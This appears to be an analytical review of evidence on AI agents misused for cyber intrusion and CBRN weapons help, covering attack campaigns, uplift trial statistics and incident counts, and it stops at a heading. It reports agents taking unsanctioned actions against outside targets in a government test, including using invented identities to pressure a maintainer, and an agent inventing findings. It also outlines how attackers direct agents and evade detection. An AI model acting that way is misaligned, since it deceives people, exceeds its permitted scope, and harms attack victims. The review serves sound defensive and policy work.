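# Misuse of AI agents for cyber intrusion and for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons guidance: the evidence and its gaps

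## What counts as misuse of an AI agent, and what counts as evidence?

An AI agent is an AI model connected to tools, such as a command line or a web browser, that carries out a task over many steps with little human direction. Misuse means that a person deliberately uses an AI system to cause harm. Two of the gravest forms that governments and AI developers study are breaking into computer networks and getting help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons. Investigators have documented real intrusions in which AI did much of the work, including an espionage campaign in 2025, but most public evidence on weapons comes from tests.

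A chatbot returns text that a person must then act on, while an agent does some of that work itself. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2026) describes four parts of an agent: a language model that reasons and plans, components that take in outside information, components that act on other software or on devices, and a memory that lasts from step to step. A filter can withhold a chatbot's harmful answer before the user sees it, but it cannot recall an email that an agent has already sent. Harm can also build up over a series of actions that each look minor.

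The boundary between an AI agent and a chatbot is a matter of degree. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) defines agents by their ability to pursue complex goals with only limited human oversight, and "limited" can describe many levels of oversight. A person who copies a chatbot's commands into a terminal and pastes the results back is doing by hand what an agent's software does automatically.

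This difference matters more for intrusion than for weapons, because an agent that can plan and run commands can in principle carry out an intrusion itself, but for now it could hardly make a weapon. An intrusion happens entirely on computers, where an agent has largely the same tools as a human intruder. Making a weapon takes physical work. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a research review that Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) wrote with guidance from more than 100 experts, notes that some specialists think novices still face serious barriers to getting equipment, obtaining regulated materials and carrying out complex procedures. An agent can explain a procedure, but in most settings a person with practical skill still has to perform it. This could change, since the same review notes that agents can now operate some laboratory equipment.

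### Agents that act unasked

Misuse requires a person with a harmful purpose. Agents sometimes take harmful actions that nobody asked for, and news stories and tallies often include these events alongside misuse.

A test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), the government body that evaluates advanced AI models, is the clearest recent example. In July 2026 AISI was comparing two cyber ranges, simulated networks where testers can safely try multi-step attacks, by running seven models on them in 122 runs. The agents had access to the open internet, and AISI had switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, the filters that normally block dangerous requests. On 28 July its security staff noticed unusual traffic leaving a test system. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, the agents had taken 19 unsanctioned actions across 10 of the runs, some of them aimed at real people and organisations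 outside the test. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code accepted into a public software project and used invented identities to press the project's maintainer to approve it, but the maintainer refused. AISI found no resulting harm.

Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, in nine of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. The Mythos 5 rate of about one run in five should not be assumed to hold elsewhere. Most of the 19 actions were part of one sustained line of activity by one agent. In some runs a misconfigured prompt led the agent to treat the task as unsolvable within the rules, but AISI also saw the behaviour where the instructions were sufficient. AISI could not establish how far the agent was treating the outside world as part of a fictional exercise.

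AISI staff had set an exercise, and the agent went outside it while trying to solve it. Nobody at AISI wanted a stranger's software project attacked, so the episode is evidence of capability, not of human intent. With the filters off, these models can devise and attempt such steps over a long stretch of work, though the serious attempts failed. The episode cannot show how often criminals use agents or what a paying customer could get from the filtered version. Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* gives the same counts but takes them from AISI's report, so it is not an independent check.

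A model's record on misuse may be a poor guide to how it behaves unprompted. Li and colleagues ran twelve models through four safety benchmarks covering harmful requests from users, hijacking by instructions hidden in outside data, and agents that break constraints in pursuit of a goal. The benchmarks' rankings of the models agreed no more than chance would produce (Kendall's W was 0.10, on a scale from 0 for no agreement to 1 for complete agreement). With only four benchmarks, the study could have missed a modest correlation. Still, developers can't show that a model stays within its instructions just by showing that it refuses to help criminals.

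If someone hijacks another person's agent by planting hidden instructions on a web page, the hijacker is misusing the agent, and the agent's user is a victim. An intrusion that a person ordered may leave much the same traces on the targeted machines as one that an agent carried out without being told to. To tell them apart, investigators need the operator's instructions, which the operator or the AI developer usually holds.

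### Four questions, four kinds of evidence

People arguing about AI misuse often confuse four questions: whether the system can do the harmful thing, whether it will agree to do it, whether it gives a person more help than they could have got by other means, and whether harm has followed. The answer to any one of these can be yes while the answer to the next is no.

Evaluators use capability tests to measure the most a model can do, with its refusals and filters removed as far as possible. For intrusion, these include written knowledge tests, capture-the-flag challenges (the solver must break into a prepared system and retrieve a hidden string) and cyber ranges. For weapons, they are mostly questions and planning tasks that experts grade. Bengio and colleagues point out that scores may be too high because the test questions were in the model's training data, or too low because evaluators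 failed to draw out its full ability. Most cyber tests also measure isolated skills, while a real intruder has to combine many of them.

Safeguard tests measure whether a model will comply with harmful requests. Testers send such requests to the product with its protections on and count how many get through. The result has little to do with capability, since a very able model may refuse nearly everything, while a weak one may comply but give useless answers. These tests matter much less for open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, because users can remove the safeguards.

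The third question calls for a controlled trial, in which researchers randomly assign people to work with or without the AI system and compare their results. The people without it are the control group, and their results show how well people do without the system. Without that comparison, a novice's success with an AI model doesn't show that the novice needed the model, since a search engine might have worked as well. In the weapons field, researchers cannot lawfully or responsibly have participants make a weapon, so they use harmless stand-in tasks, such as growing low-risk bacteria, or ask only for written plans. In *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026), participants wrote plans, which experts then graded without knowing who had used a model. Someone still has to argue that doing better at growing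 harmless bacteria or writing plans means being better able to make a weapon.

Only incident records can show whether harm has followed. They include threat reports (accounts by AI developers, security firms or governments of malicious activity they have observed), victims' disclosures and court files. These records are weak evidence of causation, because a rise in recorded attacks may come from AI, better detection or something else. Bengio and colleagues judge that such sources rarely allow confident attribution. A lack of recorded incidents is also hard to interpret, because governments often classify what they know about state weapons work, and a plot that failed early may leave no evidence.

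### Putting a number on uplift

Uplift is how much more a person achieves with an AI system than with the other means they would have used. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) lists conflicting uses of the word in the field: the research organisation RAND counts any increase in human performance from access to AI, AISI defines it in terms of bad actors and real-world harmful tasks, and OpenAI has used it for the improvement of one model version over another, with no human in the comparison. The word also implies a gain, but a trial may find none, or find that people did worse because the model misled them.

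Suppose that a trial records how many people succeed at a task. Write *p* for the success rate with AI and *q* for the rate in the control group. There are three common ways to compare them:

- The absolute difference is *p* − *q*, in percentage points.
- The risk ratio is *p* / *q*, the success rate with AI divided by the rate without it.
- The odds ratio is [*p* / (1 − *p*)] / [*q* / (1 − *q*)]. The odds are successes divided by failures, so a success rate of 60% means odds of 60 to 40, or 1.5.

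Now take two invented trials. In the first, AI raises the success rate from 2% to 4%; in the second, from 40% to 60%.

| Measure | 2% to 4% | 40% to 60% |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute difference | 2 percentage points | 20 percentage points |
| Risk ratio | 2.0 | 1.5 |
| Odds ratio | 2.04 | 2.25 |
| Extra successes per 1,000 attempts | 20 | 200 |

The first trial has the larger risk ratio, and a press release could truthfully say that AI doubled the success rate. But the absolute difference is ten times as large in the second trial, and the odds ratio is slightly larger there too. The odds ratio nearly equals the risk ratio when success is rare, but the two diverge as success becomes common. In the second trial, people with AI were 1.5 times as likely to succeed, so it would be a mistake to read the odds ratio of 2.25 as "more than twice as likely". All three measures are correct, but estimating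 harm requires the absolute difference, together with the number of people who try and the damage that each success does. A risk ratio without its baseline is close to useless for that purpose, and it has no finite value if nobody in the control group succeeds.

The necessary size of a trial also depends on the baseline. With the standard 5% threshold for false alarms and an 80% chance of detecting a real effect, researchers need about 95 people in each group to detect the rise from 40% to 60%, and about 1,140 in each to detect the rise from 2% to 4%. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends a stricter threshold of 0.5% for new claims, which raises those numbers to roughly 160 and 1,930. Trials need to be able to detect rare successes because those may be the ones that matter. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*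 (2025) suggests a group of at least 100 as a reasonable start for catching a success that occurs about 1% of the time. A group of 100 still has a 37% chance of showing no successes, and it takes about 300 people to reduce that chance to 5%. A small trial that finds "no significant uplift" may therefore have had too few people to detect a real effect.

Most trials allow the control group ordinary internet access, which now includes AI. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting chemical and biological evaluations, warns that control participants can meet AI through search engines or consult commercial models after hours. This usually shrinks the measured effect. If a quarter of the control group in the second invented trial secretly used the same AI system and gained as much from it as the treatment group, the control rate would rise from 40% to 45% and the apparent uplift would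 fall from 20 points to 15. The right comparison also depends on the trial's purpose. A regulator deciding whether to allow another model onto the market wants to know what it adds to the models people already have, and a control group restricted to a search engine can't show that.

When people use the model also matters. Gupta and colleagues separate generative uplift, where people use the model to write a plan from scratch, from revisionist uplift, where they write a plan without the model and then use it to improve the plan. Revisionist uplift is harder to interpret, because people who return to their own work for a second day might have improved it without the model.

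### Whose uplift?

A novice is a person without training in the field tested, though the exact cutoff varies by study. For the biological part of their study, Gupta and colleagues required participants to have completed at least one college-level course in a relevant life science and to have no more than an unfinished degree, or equivalent experience. The nuclear part had no minimum and a maximum of two courses. They excluded people with no skill in the other fields and anyone with medium or high skill in all of them.

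Skilled criminals already know how to break into networks or can buy the means, so AI may help them mainly by increasing the number of attacks they can carry out. In the Google DeepMind paper *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*, Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues (2025) distinguish capability uplift, which lets more people launch sophisticated attacks, from throughput uplift, which makes attacks faster and more numerous. A trial that records only whether participants finish a task will miss throughput uplift. If experienced intruders succeed equally often with and without AI, the absolute difference in success rates is zero and the risk ratio is 1, so the trial measures no uplift even if AI cuts the time needed from a fortnight to an afternoon.

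State groups have money, staff, time and secrecy. When they carry out intrusions, they may care about running more operations at once or staying undetected. They can employ the weapons specialists whom a novice would use an AI model to replace. They also work in teams, whereas most trials test individuals. Bengio and colleagues report that it is still disputed whether dangerous AI capabilities mainly make existing experts more efficient or enable people who could do little before.

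Trials are poorly suited to resolving that dispute because of who takes part. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* predicts that most uplift studies will recruit college students, who tend to be motivated and already familiar with AI. A model that shows no measurable effect among students may still help a trained chemist, and a large effect among students implies little about a state laboratory that did not need the help. Even for novices, a result applies only to the task and model version tested. A properly limited claim would specify the participants, the task, the kind of AI access, what the control group had instead, and the effect size with its margin of error.

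## What do documented intrusions show about attackers' use of agents?

Investigators seldom see all of an AI-assisted intrusion. An AI developer can read what an attacker asked its model to do, but usually can't see what happens to the stolen data afterwards. A security firm may find the attacker's server but never learn who was using it. In the best-documented cases from 2025 and 2026, however, investigators could tell which stages the agents handled and which decisions people still made.

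### The espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in 2025

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected an espionage operation that used Claude Code, its programming agent. It attributed the operation to a Chinese state-sponsored group, which it labeled GTG-1002, and spent ten days tracing the group's activity while banning its accounts and warning its targets. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) reports roughly 30 targets, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed "a handful" of successful intrusions but gave no exact number.

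The attackers had built software that split each operation into small technical tasks and handed them to several copies of Claude. They deceived the model about the purpose of the work. People chose the targets. The agents then mapped each target's network, looked for weaknesses, wrote and tested attack code, collected passwords, moved from one machine to the next and sorted the stolen data by intelligence value. The agents relied mostly on ordinary open-source security tools. A person had to approve the move from mapping to attacking, the use of stolen passwords to go deeper into a network, and the final choice of data to take.

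Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work. It based the estimate on the pace of activity, the volume of requests and the pattern of use, but the report doesn't define a unit of work. The human share would be near zero if measured in requests, because Claude made several per second at the peak, but much higher if measured in decisions that steered the operation. The report gives working times for two examples. In one, Claude worked for one to four hours and the operator for two to ten minutes. In the other, Claude worked for two to six hours and the operator for five to twenty minutes. If the operator's shortest time in each example goes with Claude's shortest, and the longest with the longest, people supplied about 3 to 5% of the working time.

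Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes invented them. It reported passwords that did not work and presented publicly available information as an important discovery. The operators had to check its results, which Anthropic called an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. The report gives no error rate, so we cannot tell how much of the time saved was spent checking.

*Agentic Artificial Intelligence and Cyberattacks*, a Congressional Research Service report, notes that some outside researchers question how well the campaign succeeded and how autonomous it was. Anthropic's report offers little evidence to settle either question. It names no victims and includes neither logs nor the technical traces, such as server addresses, that security firms often publish so that others can search their own networks. Anthropic claimed only modest success, since most of the 30 targets apparently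 withstood the attack. Because it had approval points, the campaign can fairly be called largely but not fully autonomous.

Anthropic later wrote, in an analysis of attackers' methods, that GTG-1002 had the maximum risk score of 100 although it used about as many techniques as medium-risk actors. Anthropic attributed the difference to the campaign's use of an agent to link the techniques together. This explanation is narrower and more precise than the company's original claim, but critics still cannot check the records behind that claim.

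In August 2025 Anthropic disclosed a similar, earlier operation in which one criminal used Claude Code for nearly every step of a data-extortion scheme against at least 17 organisations, from finding vulnerable systems to setting the ransom (Help Net Security, *Agentic AI coding assistant helped attacker breach, extort 17 distinct organizations*, 2025). A person directed that operation throughout, whereas GTG-1002's operators, by Anthropic's account, stepped in only at a few decision points while the agents worked on several targets at once.

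### Five groups in Anthropic's 2026 report

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Its claims are easier to check than those in the GTG-1002 report, because it lists technical traces for several of the groups. Anthropic chose the most notable and novel cases, so they are a poor guide to typical misuse. All the cyber cases involved Anthropic's Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models, and none involved the more capable Fable or Mythos.

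People kept the most control over their agents in an espionage operation that Anthropic calls GTG-20006 and links to the Russian state. The operators targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe, and stole email from at least eight. They also stole more than 300,000 national identity records from a North African government authority. Agents researched the targets, prepared and sent deceptive emails, ran commands inside victims' networks and organised hundreds of gigabytes of stolen data. A person made each targeting decision and refined the agents' standing instructions when needed.

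The same group had agents monitor whether security products recognised its malware and rewrite the malware until the products no longer recognised it. Defenders have long relied on detection to force attackers to replace their tools. Anthropic argues that automation shifts the burden back onto defenders, because attackers could now replace their tools faster than defenders learn to recognise them. It qualifies this claim with "at least in theory" and gives no figures for how long the rewriting took or how long the new versions went undetected.

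Suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal collective known for stealing data and threatening to publish it, gave agents more freedom. One affiliate broke into a software provider and extracted data belonging to about 200 of its customers. The attackers also copied more than 2,100 sets of login tokens from over 40 companies in about 34 hours. Anthropic says that agents did nearly all of that work. In a separate intrusion, the attackers went from one stolen credential to full control of a company's cloud systems in roughly three hours. Some of the attackers' claims about their access remain unconfirmed. For example, Anthropic reports that they claimed they could remotely control the charging current of electric-car chargers belonging to an energy company's customers.

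A single French-speaking activist, GTG-50029, targeted European political parties, media outlets, think-tanks and their software suppliers. The activist broke into at least 14 of the 42 organisations on the target list. Agents took about 140,000 records that included people's political opinions from one campaign-management platform. The activist then built a site where anyone could look up members of the targeted political movement by name. The campaign ran for a month on stolen API keys, which are credentials that let software use a paid AI service at the key owner's expense.

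GTG-50020, a Russian-speaking criminal who had stolen from hotel-booking and financial platforms, began attacking AI companies. After one successful attack on an AI vendor, the actor used the same method against roughly thirty AI companies in about four days. Anthropic does not say how many of those attempts worked. The actor's stated aim was access to an unreleased Claude model, but every attempt to reach it failed.

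The most unusual operators were a Chinese-speaking group, GTG-10007, that included two undergraduates at a university in Hunan. They targeted about fifty organisations and, according to Anthropic, took data from or gained entry to at least three: an education-technology company, a retailer and a Southeast Asian government agency. Their agents searched security products for unknown flaws and collected public documents on a schedule, even while the operators were away. People worked alongside the agents during intrusions. In one month, the search found more than a dozen "possible" flaws in network equipment. The group confirmed several flaws in a security product, but only in its own laboratory.

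Across these cases, people kept control of choosing targets, reviewing results and making money. Anthropic warns against treating autonomy as a measure of harm, because several of the most serious compromises came from operations that a person directed at every step. An attacker with a good way into a valuable target may have no reason to leave the work to an agent.

### What attackers left on open servers

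Anthropic can see only the use of its own models. Other investigators have learned more from servers that some attackers carelessly left open to the internet.

TrendAI, the enterprise security division of Trend Micro, examined three such servers that attackers had used against organisations in Japan. An operator on one of them was running CyberStrikeAI, an open-source tool for penetration testing, which means attacking a system with its owner's permission to find its weaknesses. The Hacker News' *CyberStrikeAI Uses 44 AI Agents to Automate Hacking Operations Against Japan Targets* (2026) reports that the tool divided the work among 44 agents. Its workflow ran from surveying a target to taking data and writing a report. At least 19 organisations, at least 16 of them in Japan, underwent what TrendAI called "validation activity" in a short period in October 2026.

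That phrase means the agents tested for weaknesses, not that they got in, and TrendAI's figures do not include a count of breaches. The number of agents, 44, is also a poor measure of capability, because a designer can divide the same work among four agents or forty. TrendAI could not tell which AI models the attackers used.

AI did much less on the other two servers. One belonged to an attacker who led the work personally and used a language model to speed up planning and tool-building over 24 days in August and September. The attacker broke into a mapping server that still had its default password and took land records, commercial records and email data. The other belonged to an experienced operator who had run at least six campaigns since January and used AI only to develop tools and scripts. TrendAI found no evidence that the three operators were connected. If its researchers had found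 only the first server, they might have concluded that agents now carry out most of the work in intrusions.

The most complete view of agents at work comes from Snorre Fagerland, a researcher at the security firm NorForge. From about 2 October 2026, he found roughly two dozen exposed copies of Cairn, an open-source problem-solving platform for agents, that people were using maliciously. He could watch them set tasks and the agents carry them out. *How A Chinese-Speaking Hacker Used AI Agents To Breach Over 100 Companies*, a Reuters account published by NDTV, focuses on the most prolific operator. Starting on 25 September, this operator sent agents against more than 1,200 websites, mainly online shops in the United States, Canada, Australia and Japan, and broke into sites belonging to more than 100 companies.

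The operator's instructions were fewer than 100 Chinese characters long and named some preferred tactics. The agents did nearly everything else, and a successful break-in typically took them about 23 hours. In one case they found no weakness in a large company's main application, so they searched for related systems and located a control panel. After hours of trial and error, they reported that they could run commands on the server. Fagerland, who has worked in security for nearly three decades, said that such solutions were not straightforward to find.

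He put the cost at about $5,000 in AI usage, or $50 for each success and about $4 for each site attempted. TechRadar's *Chinese hacker hits over 100 company websites using AI agents* notes that the figure is an estimate rather than a billed amount, and that the models are hard to identify, though the operator seems likely to have used Claude Code with a DeepSeek model. The figure also excludes the operator's time.

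Reuters checked the Cairn records by contacting victims it had identified from them. The farm-equipment maker Deere said it had taken remedial action and had no indication that anyone had accessed sensitive information. The appliance company SharkNinja said the attack had reached a separate site that held only product-support information. Two smaller businesses also acknowledged break-ins, while the engine maker Cummins was still investigating a report about a supplier-run site. Other victims did not reply. Most of the count of 100 therefore depends on the Cairn records, and agents' reports of their own success can be false, as GTG-1002's operators discovered. Reuters could not establish how much data the attacker took, if any.

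### ARTEX and the FBI alert

A developer using the name Autumn-27 released ARTEX, another open-source penetration-testing tool, on the code-sharing site GitHub in July 2026, and criminals were using it by August. The developer withdrew it on 8 October after reports of abuse, but copies and a paid version still circulate. ARTEX connects to outside AI models rather than containing its own, and its agents survey targets, find and exploit weaknesses, and steal data with little human input.

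The FBI issued an alert about ARTEX on 13 November. Infosecurity Magazine's *FBI Highlights Growing Abuse of AI-Driven Pentesting Framework ARTEX* reports that attackers had used the tool against many sectors worldwide, and that some had gone from first targeting a system to privileged access in under three hours. On the attacker-controlled copies that analysts examined, Chinese models were the most common, led by DeepSeek's low-cost Flash models. Account bans at Anthropic or OpenAI would not affect attackers using the Chinese models. Soha's *FBI cảnh báo tin tặc lợi dụng công cụ AI ARTEX*, a Vietnamese report on the alert, adds that the three-hour figure came from Microsoft data and that the FBI did not publish the total number of organisations breached. The three-hour figure describes only some intrusions, so it should not be read as an average.

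News outlets disagree about how far one of the attacks in the alert reached. In October attackers compromised a cloud backup service of the software company ConnectWise and used it to try to get into its customers' Microsoft 365 systems. Anews' *FBI warns hackers using AI-powered tool to automate cyberattacks worldwide* (2026) quotes the FBI as describing "attempted authentication" against more than 2,250 customer environments, and NDTV Profit's *AI-Powered Hacking Threat* also describes attempted sign-ins. But Infosecurity Magazine wrote that the compromise had "enabled access" to those environments, and The Vanguard USA's *FBI Warns ARTEX AI Agents Automate Cyberattacks* also treats them as accessed. The FBI's wording is the better guide. According to iAfrica's *FBI Warns AI Hacking Tool ARTEX Is Powering Fast, Automated Cyberattacks Worldwide*, the security firm Huntress identified at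 least 162 compromised environments, about 7% of those targeted.

Reports differ more on Vapor Panda, a Chinese espionage group that also used ARTEX. iAfrica reports that the group targeted more than 200 organisations in 14 countries and compromised at least nine. The Vanguard USA reports that it breached about 140 targets in 11 days. Both cite the security firm CrowdStrike. Both counts could be true, because nine is a minimum, but the agents would look unreliable if they succeeded nine times in 200 attempts and formidable if they succeeded 140 times. Neither number can support a conclusion without CrowdStrike's own data.

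ARTEX was also used in two South Korean cases. A Chinese-speaking attacker combined it with Claude Code against Shinhan, KB Kookmin and Hana banks and exposed the personal data of about 67,000 people. Separately, iAfrica reports that South Korean police arrested seven people over attacks on more than 90 organisations that yielded about 8.2 million records, mostly with the help of ARTEX. Police with suspects in custody can ask what each person did and what the tool did, which other investigators have to infer, but iAfrica's short account doesn't include those details. It is also unclear whether "mostly" refers to the attacks or to the records.

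Amazon's evidence came from decoys, computers that it runs to attract and record attackers. According to The Vanguard USA, the decoys recorded activity by ARTEX agents between 3 October and 5 November. In the most prominent campaign, attackers stole credentials for AI services and used them to pay for the search for more credentials. Decoys directly record what agents attempt, but they have no real defences or data, so they can't show how often the agents succeed against real systems.

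### Google's change of view between September and November

In early September 2026 Google's Threat Intelligence Group wrote that it had not yet seen attackers use fully autonomous pipelines against real targets. Help Net Security's *Threat actors are giving AI agents a bigger role in cyberattacks* (2026) reported this statement and described a case that came close. A suspected criminal set up agents inside one victim's cloud systems and used them to collect thousands of other parties' credentials in under six hours. The agents scanned for weaknesses and fixed their own technical problems. Mandiant, Google's incident-response unit, investigated the case, so the finding did not depend only on Google's monitoring of its own models.

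Ten weeks later Google reported that attackers had automated the discovery and exploitation of flaws "without a human in the loop for the first time". The evidence, described in Help Net Security's *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (2026), was an exposed server with a framework called exploit_agent, which connected to several language models. The framework followed security updates to popular web applications, identified the flaws they fixed, and wrote and ran attacks on sites that had not yet installed the updates. The server also held data stolen from victims. Notes in Russian called the arrangement a pilot, and the operator seemed interested in French media, entertainment and education sites.

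Some coverage went further than the evidence. Kumari's *Google flags first autonomous AI cyberattack, warns of growing threats* describes the case as the first fully automated attack, but Google's claim concerned finding and exploiting flaws. Google also found scripts on the server that could have supported later stages, such as exploring a victim's network and keeping access to it, but their presence does not establish that an agent chose or ran them. ETV Bharat's *Google Finds Hackers Using AI Agents To Launch Attacks* (2026) gives no count of the sites the framework attacked or breached. Without that count, the stolen data shows that the operator had some success, but not how often or by what means.

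Language models are also particularly well suited to exploiting flaws that a vendor has already fixed. NTN24's *Google lanza preocupante advertencia sobre la IA en manos de ciberdelincuentes* reports Google's explanation that the attacker can concentrate on a limited set of material, such as the old and new versions of the code and the release notes, while a search for unknown flaws must cover much more. The framework's success with already-fixed flaws is therefore weak evidence that it could find unknown ones.

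### Can agents run a whole attack?

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which Bengio and colleagues published in February, judged that agents could not reliably run whole attacks unaided. GTG-1002 is consistent with that judgment, since its operators approved the main steps and had to check the model's claims.

By November, the evidence on whether agents could carry out intrusions unaided had changed. Fagerland concluded from the Cairn records that commercially available agents could complete complex intrusions from start to finish without human intervention. If he is right, agents can now get into some real systems without a person's approval or advice.

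Attackers' agents still fail most of the time. The Cairn operator's agents got into roughly one site in twelve, and the operator had no particular reason to choose these public websites over others. Unreliable agents also produce a lot of useless material. Help Net Security reports that after fixes for two flaws in the programming language PHP came out on 21 October, hundreds of supposed exploits that did not work appeared online, and security staff had to check each one. Google attributes such material to language models.

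How much reliability an attacker needs depends on their goal. A criminal who will rob any online shop can accept eleven failures for each success when an attempt costs $4, but an intelligence service that needs one particular ministry's files can't, and a noisy failure may alert the ministry. Google observes that the current tools "trade stealth for velocity" and leave traces that make them easier to catch. These risks may explain why the operators of GTG-20006, who had specific people and ministries in mind, made the targeting decisions themselves.

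"Whole attack" is also ambiguous. Agents have carried one out if the term means getting from a target's address to control of a machine, but none of these cases qualifies if it also covers choosing the victim, recognising what is worth taking and turning it into money or intelligence. TechRadar reports that the Cairn operator wanted lasting access to shopping and payment systems in order to steal money later, but the theft had not been observed. The February assessment still holds for attacks in this broader sense and for attacks on any one chosen target, but it no longer holds for attacks on large numbers of weakly defended sites.

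### Speed and scale, new techniques, or new attackers?

The cases best support the claim that agents let attackers work faster and at greater scale. The figures below cover attempts, successes or both, depending on what investigators reported.

| Operation | Source of the figures | Attempted | Breached |
|---|---|---|---|
| GTG-1002, espionage | Anthropic | about 30 organisations | "a handful" |
| GTG-10007, espionage | Anthropic | about 50 organisations | at least 3 |
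| GTG-50029, lone activist | Anthropic | 42 organisations | at least 14 |
| CyberStrikeAI operator | TrendAI | at least 19 organisations | not stated |
| Cairn operator | NorForge and Reuters | more than 1,200 websites | more than 100 companies |
| ConnectWise customers | FBI and Huntress | more than 2,250 environments | at least 162 |
| Vapor Panda | CrowdStrike, through two news outlets | more than 200 organisations | at least 9, or about 140 |

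The rows are not directly comparable, because an attempted sign-in takes a moment, while the Cairn agents could work on a site for a day. In the Cairn campaign, which lasted less than a month, a hundred successful break-ins at 23 hours each come to roughly 2,300 hours of work, more than a full-time employee works in a year. A skilled person might have needed fewer hours per site, but could not have worked on so many sites at once.

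Attackers scanned the internet on a large scale before they had language models, but conventional scanners run the same tests everywhere, and a person has to take over when a system looks unfamiliar. Agents can now do some of the work of adapting to unfamiliar systems. Rodriguez and colleagues call the resulting increase in the speed and number of attacks "throughput uplift". Its size is unknown because nobody knows what the same attackers would have done in the same weeks without agents. Anthropic says its 2026 report attempts to measure uplift in speed, scale and depth, but the report's comparisons with earlier attackers are its investigators' judgements.

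There is less evidence of new techniques. Anthropic wrote that none of the operations in its 2026 report depended on a wholly new technique, and Google found that the mechanics of intrusion had stayed the same. TrendAI's researchers concluded that "the work still consists of looking for unlocked doors". Their agreement is more persuasive because all three companies sell AI or security products and could gain from describing something more alarming.

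Attackers have used AI to find new flaws, though, which is different from inventing a new kind of attack. The activist in GTG-50029 used Claude to develop an attack on a previously undocumented flaw in widely used website software, and it worked on at least four sites. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (May 2026) also covers attackers' use of AI to exploit software flaws. In it, Google wrote that an attacker had planned to use one exploit on a wide scale, and that Google's early discovery may have prevented this. If agents make such finds routine, installing updates promptly will protect defenders less, because no update exists for a flaw that only the attacker knows.

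Attackers also steal access to AI services. ShinyHunters affiliates and GTG-50020 stole victims' API keys and switched their own agents to them, so the victims paid for further attacks. They used familiar methods to steal the keys, but having the keys directly increased their capacity to attack.

The claim that agents let unskilled people carry out sophisticated attacks has the least support, although officials and companies make it confidently. The FBI stated that ARTEX enables people "with minimal technical expertise" to run complex operations against many targets. A section of Anthropic's 2026 report is titled "Sophisticated attacks no longer require sophisticated attackers". Both may be right about what the tools permit. But to show that an unskilled person has carried out such an attack, an investigator would have to know what the attacker could do beforehand, and that information is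 most often missing.

The cases that include details about the attackers mostly point to prior skill, and none of these attackers is clearly a novice. GTG-1002 and GTG-20006 were professional espionage operations. GTG-50020 had a history of intrusions. The students in GTG-10007 were studying computer and communication engineering, and one member of the group had interned at a security company and was interviewing for a job in offensive operations. The Cairn operator knew enough to specify tactics.

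The best evidence that agents reduce what intruders need to know comes from the ShinyHunters cases. Anthropic observed that the operators often set a general goal and may not have understood the systems they were attacking, because the agent worked out the details. Intruders used to have to learn an unfamiliar company's systems themselves. Agents seem to have removed that requirement for people who already knew how to obtain stolen credentials and extort money. The case of the seven people arrested in South Korea could provide a stronger test if police or prosecutors disclosed what training the suspects had and what they had done before ARTEX appeared in July.

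## How complete is the public record of AI-assisted intrusions?

The intrusions described so far became public because someone noticed them, recognised that AI was involved and decided to publish. Nobody knows how many others there were. Several organisations have tried to count the published cases, and their counts rose steeply in 2026. Some of that rise almost certainly reflects an increase in intrusions, because tools such as ARTEX did not exist a year earlier, but the counts cannot show how much.

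### A ledger of published attacks

An online ledger called *AI Hacking Incidents* (2026) tries to track cyberattacks since January 2023 in which the attackers used AI. On 17 November 2026 it had 289 entries from 240 sources. Each entry is one operation that an AI developer, a security firm, a government or the press has reported, and in which someone has stated or credibly suspected the use of AI. The ledger grades the evidence for that use:

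| Grade | Evidence required | Entries | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confirmed | The AI developer, the victim, a government or the main investigator states that the attackers used AI and has evidence such as the developer's logs or recovered prompts | 146 | 51% |
| Strong | A credible firm or agency infers AI use from what the attackers left behind, such as code that appears machine-written | 110 | 38% |
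| Suspected | AI use is plausible, but the evidence is thin, second-hand or based on the attacker's own claim | 33 | 11% |

"Confirmed" applies only to the use of AI. A confirmed attack may have failed, or the attackers may have used AI for something minor.

Only 57 of the ledger's entries (20%) have two or more independent publishers. Another 201 (70%) have one, and the ledger's only source for the other 31 (11%) is an incident database. So at least 89 of the 146 confirmed entries lack a second independent publisher. Those entries may still be accurate, since often only the company that holds the logs can confirm that attackers used AI, as with Anthropic and GTG-1002. Outsiders then have to rely on that company's account.

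The ledger also records how much of each attack AI carried out. It did some of the work itself in none of the 27 entries for 2024, 13 of the 80 for 2025 (16%) and 79 of the 177 for 2026 (45%). The AI was semi-autonomous in most of these 92 cases and ran the attack on its own in 25, or 9% of the whole ledger. The entries are not a random sample of AI-assisted attacks, so the rise from 16% to 45% does not establish a similar rise across all such attacks, although in a random sample it would be far too large to attribute to chance. The compilers caution that their counts show "what got noticed and written up".

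The ledger's total of 289 includes fraud as well as intrusions. Judging by their titles, all five entries for 2023 and at least ten of the 27 for 2024 concern faked voices or faces, and the earliest is a fake kidnapping with a cloned voice. The share of cases in which AI did attack work therefore depends partly on how many such scams are included. If journalists reported fewer deepfake scams and more attacks by agents, that share would rise even if criminals had changed nothing.

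Counting by operation also hides scale, because the ledger records a campaign against 1,200 websites and a single faked phone call as one entry each. All five entries dated to February 2024 are groups that used ChatGPT, which suggests that the entries came from one announcement rather than a sudden burst of activity.

### Do the counts include developers' own tests?

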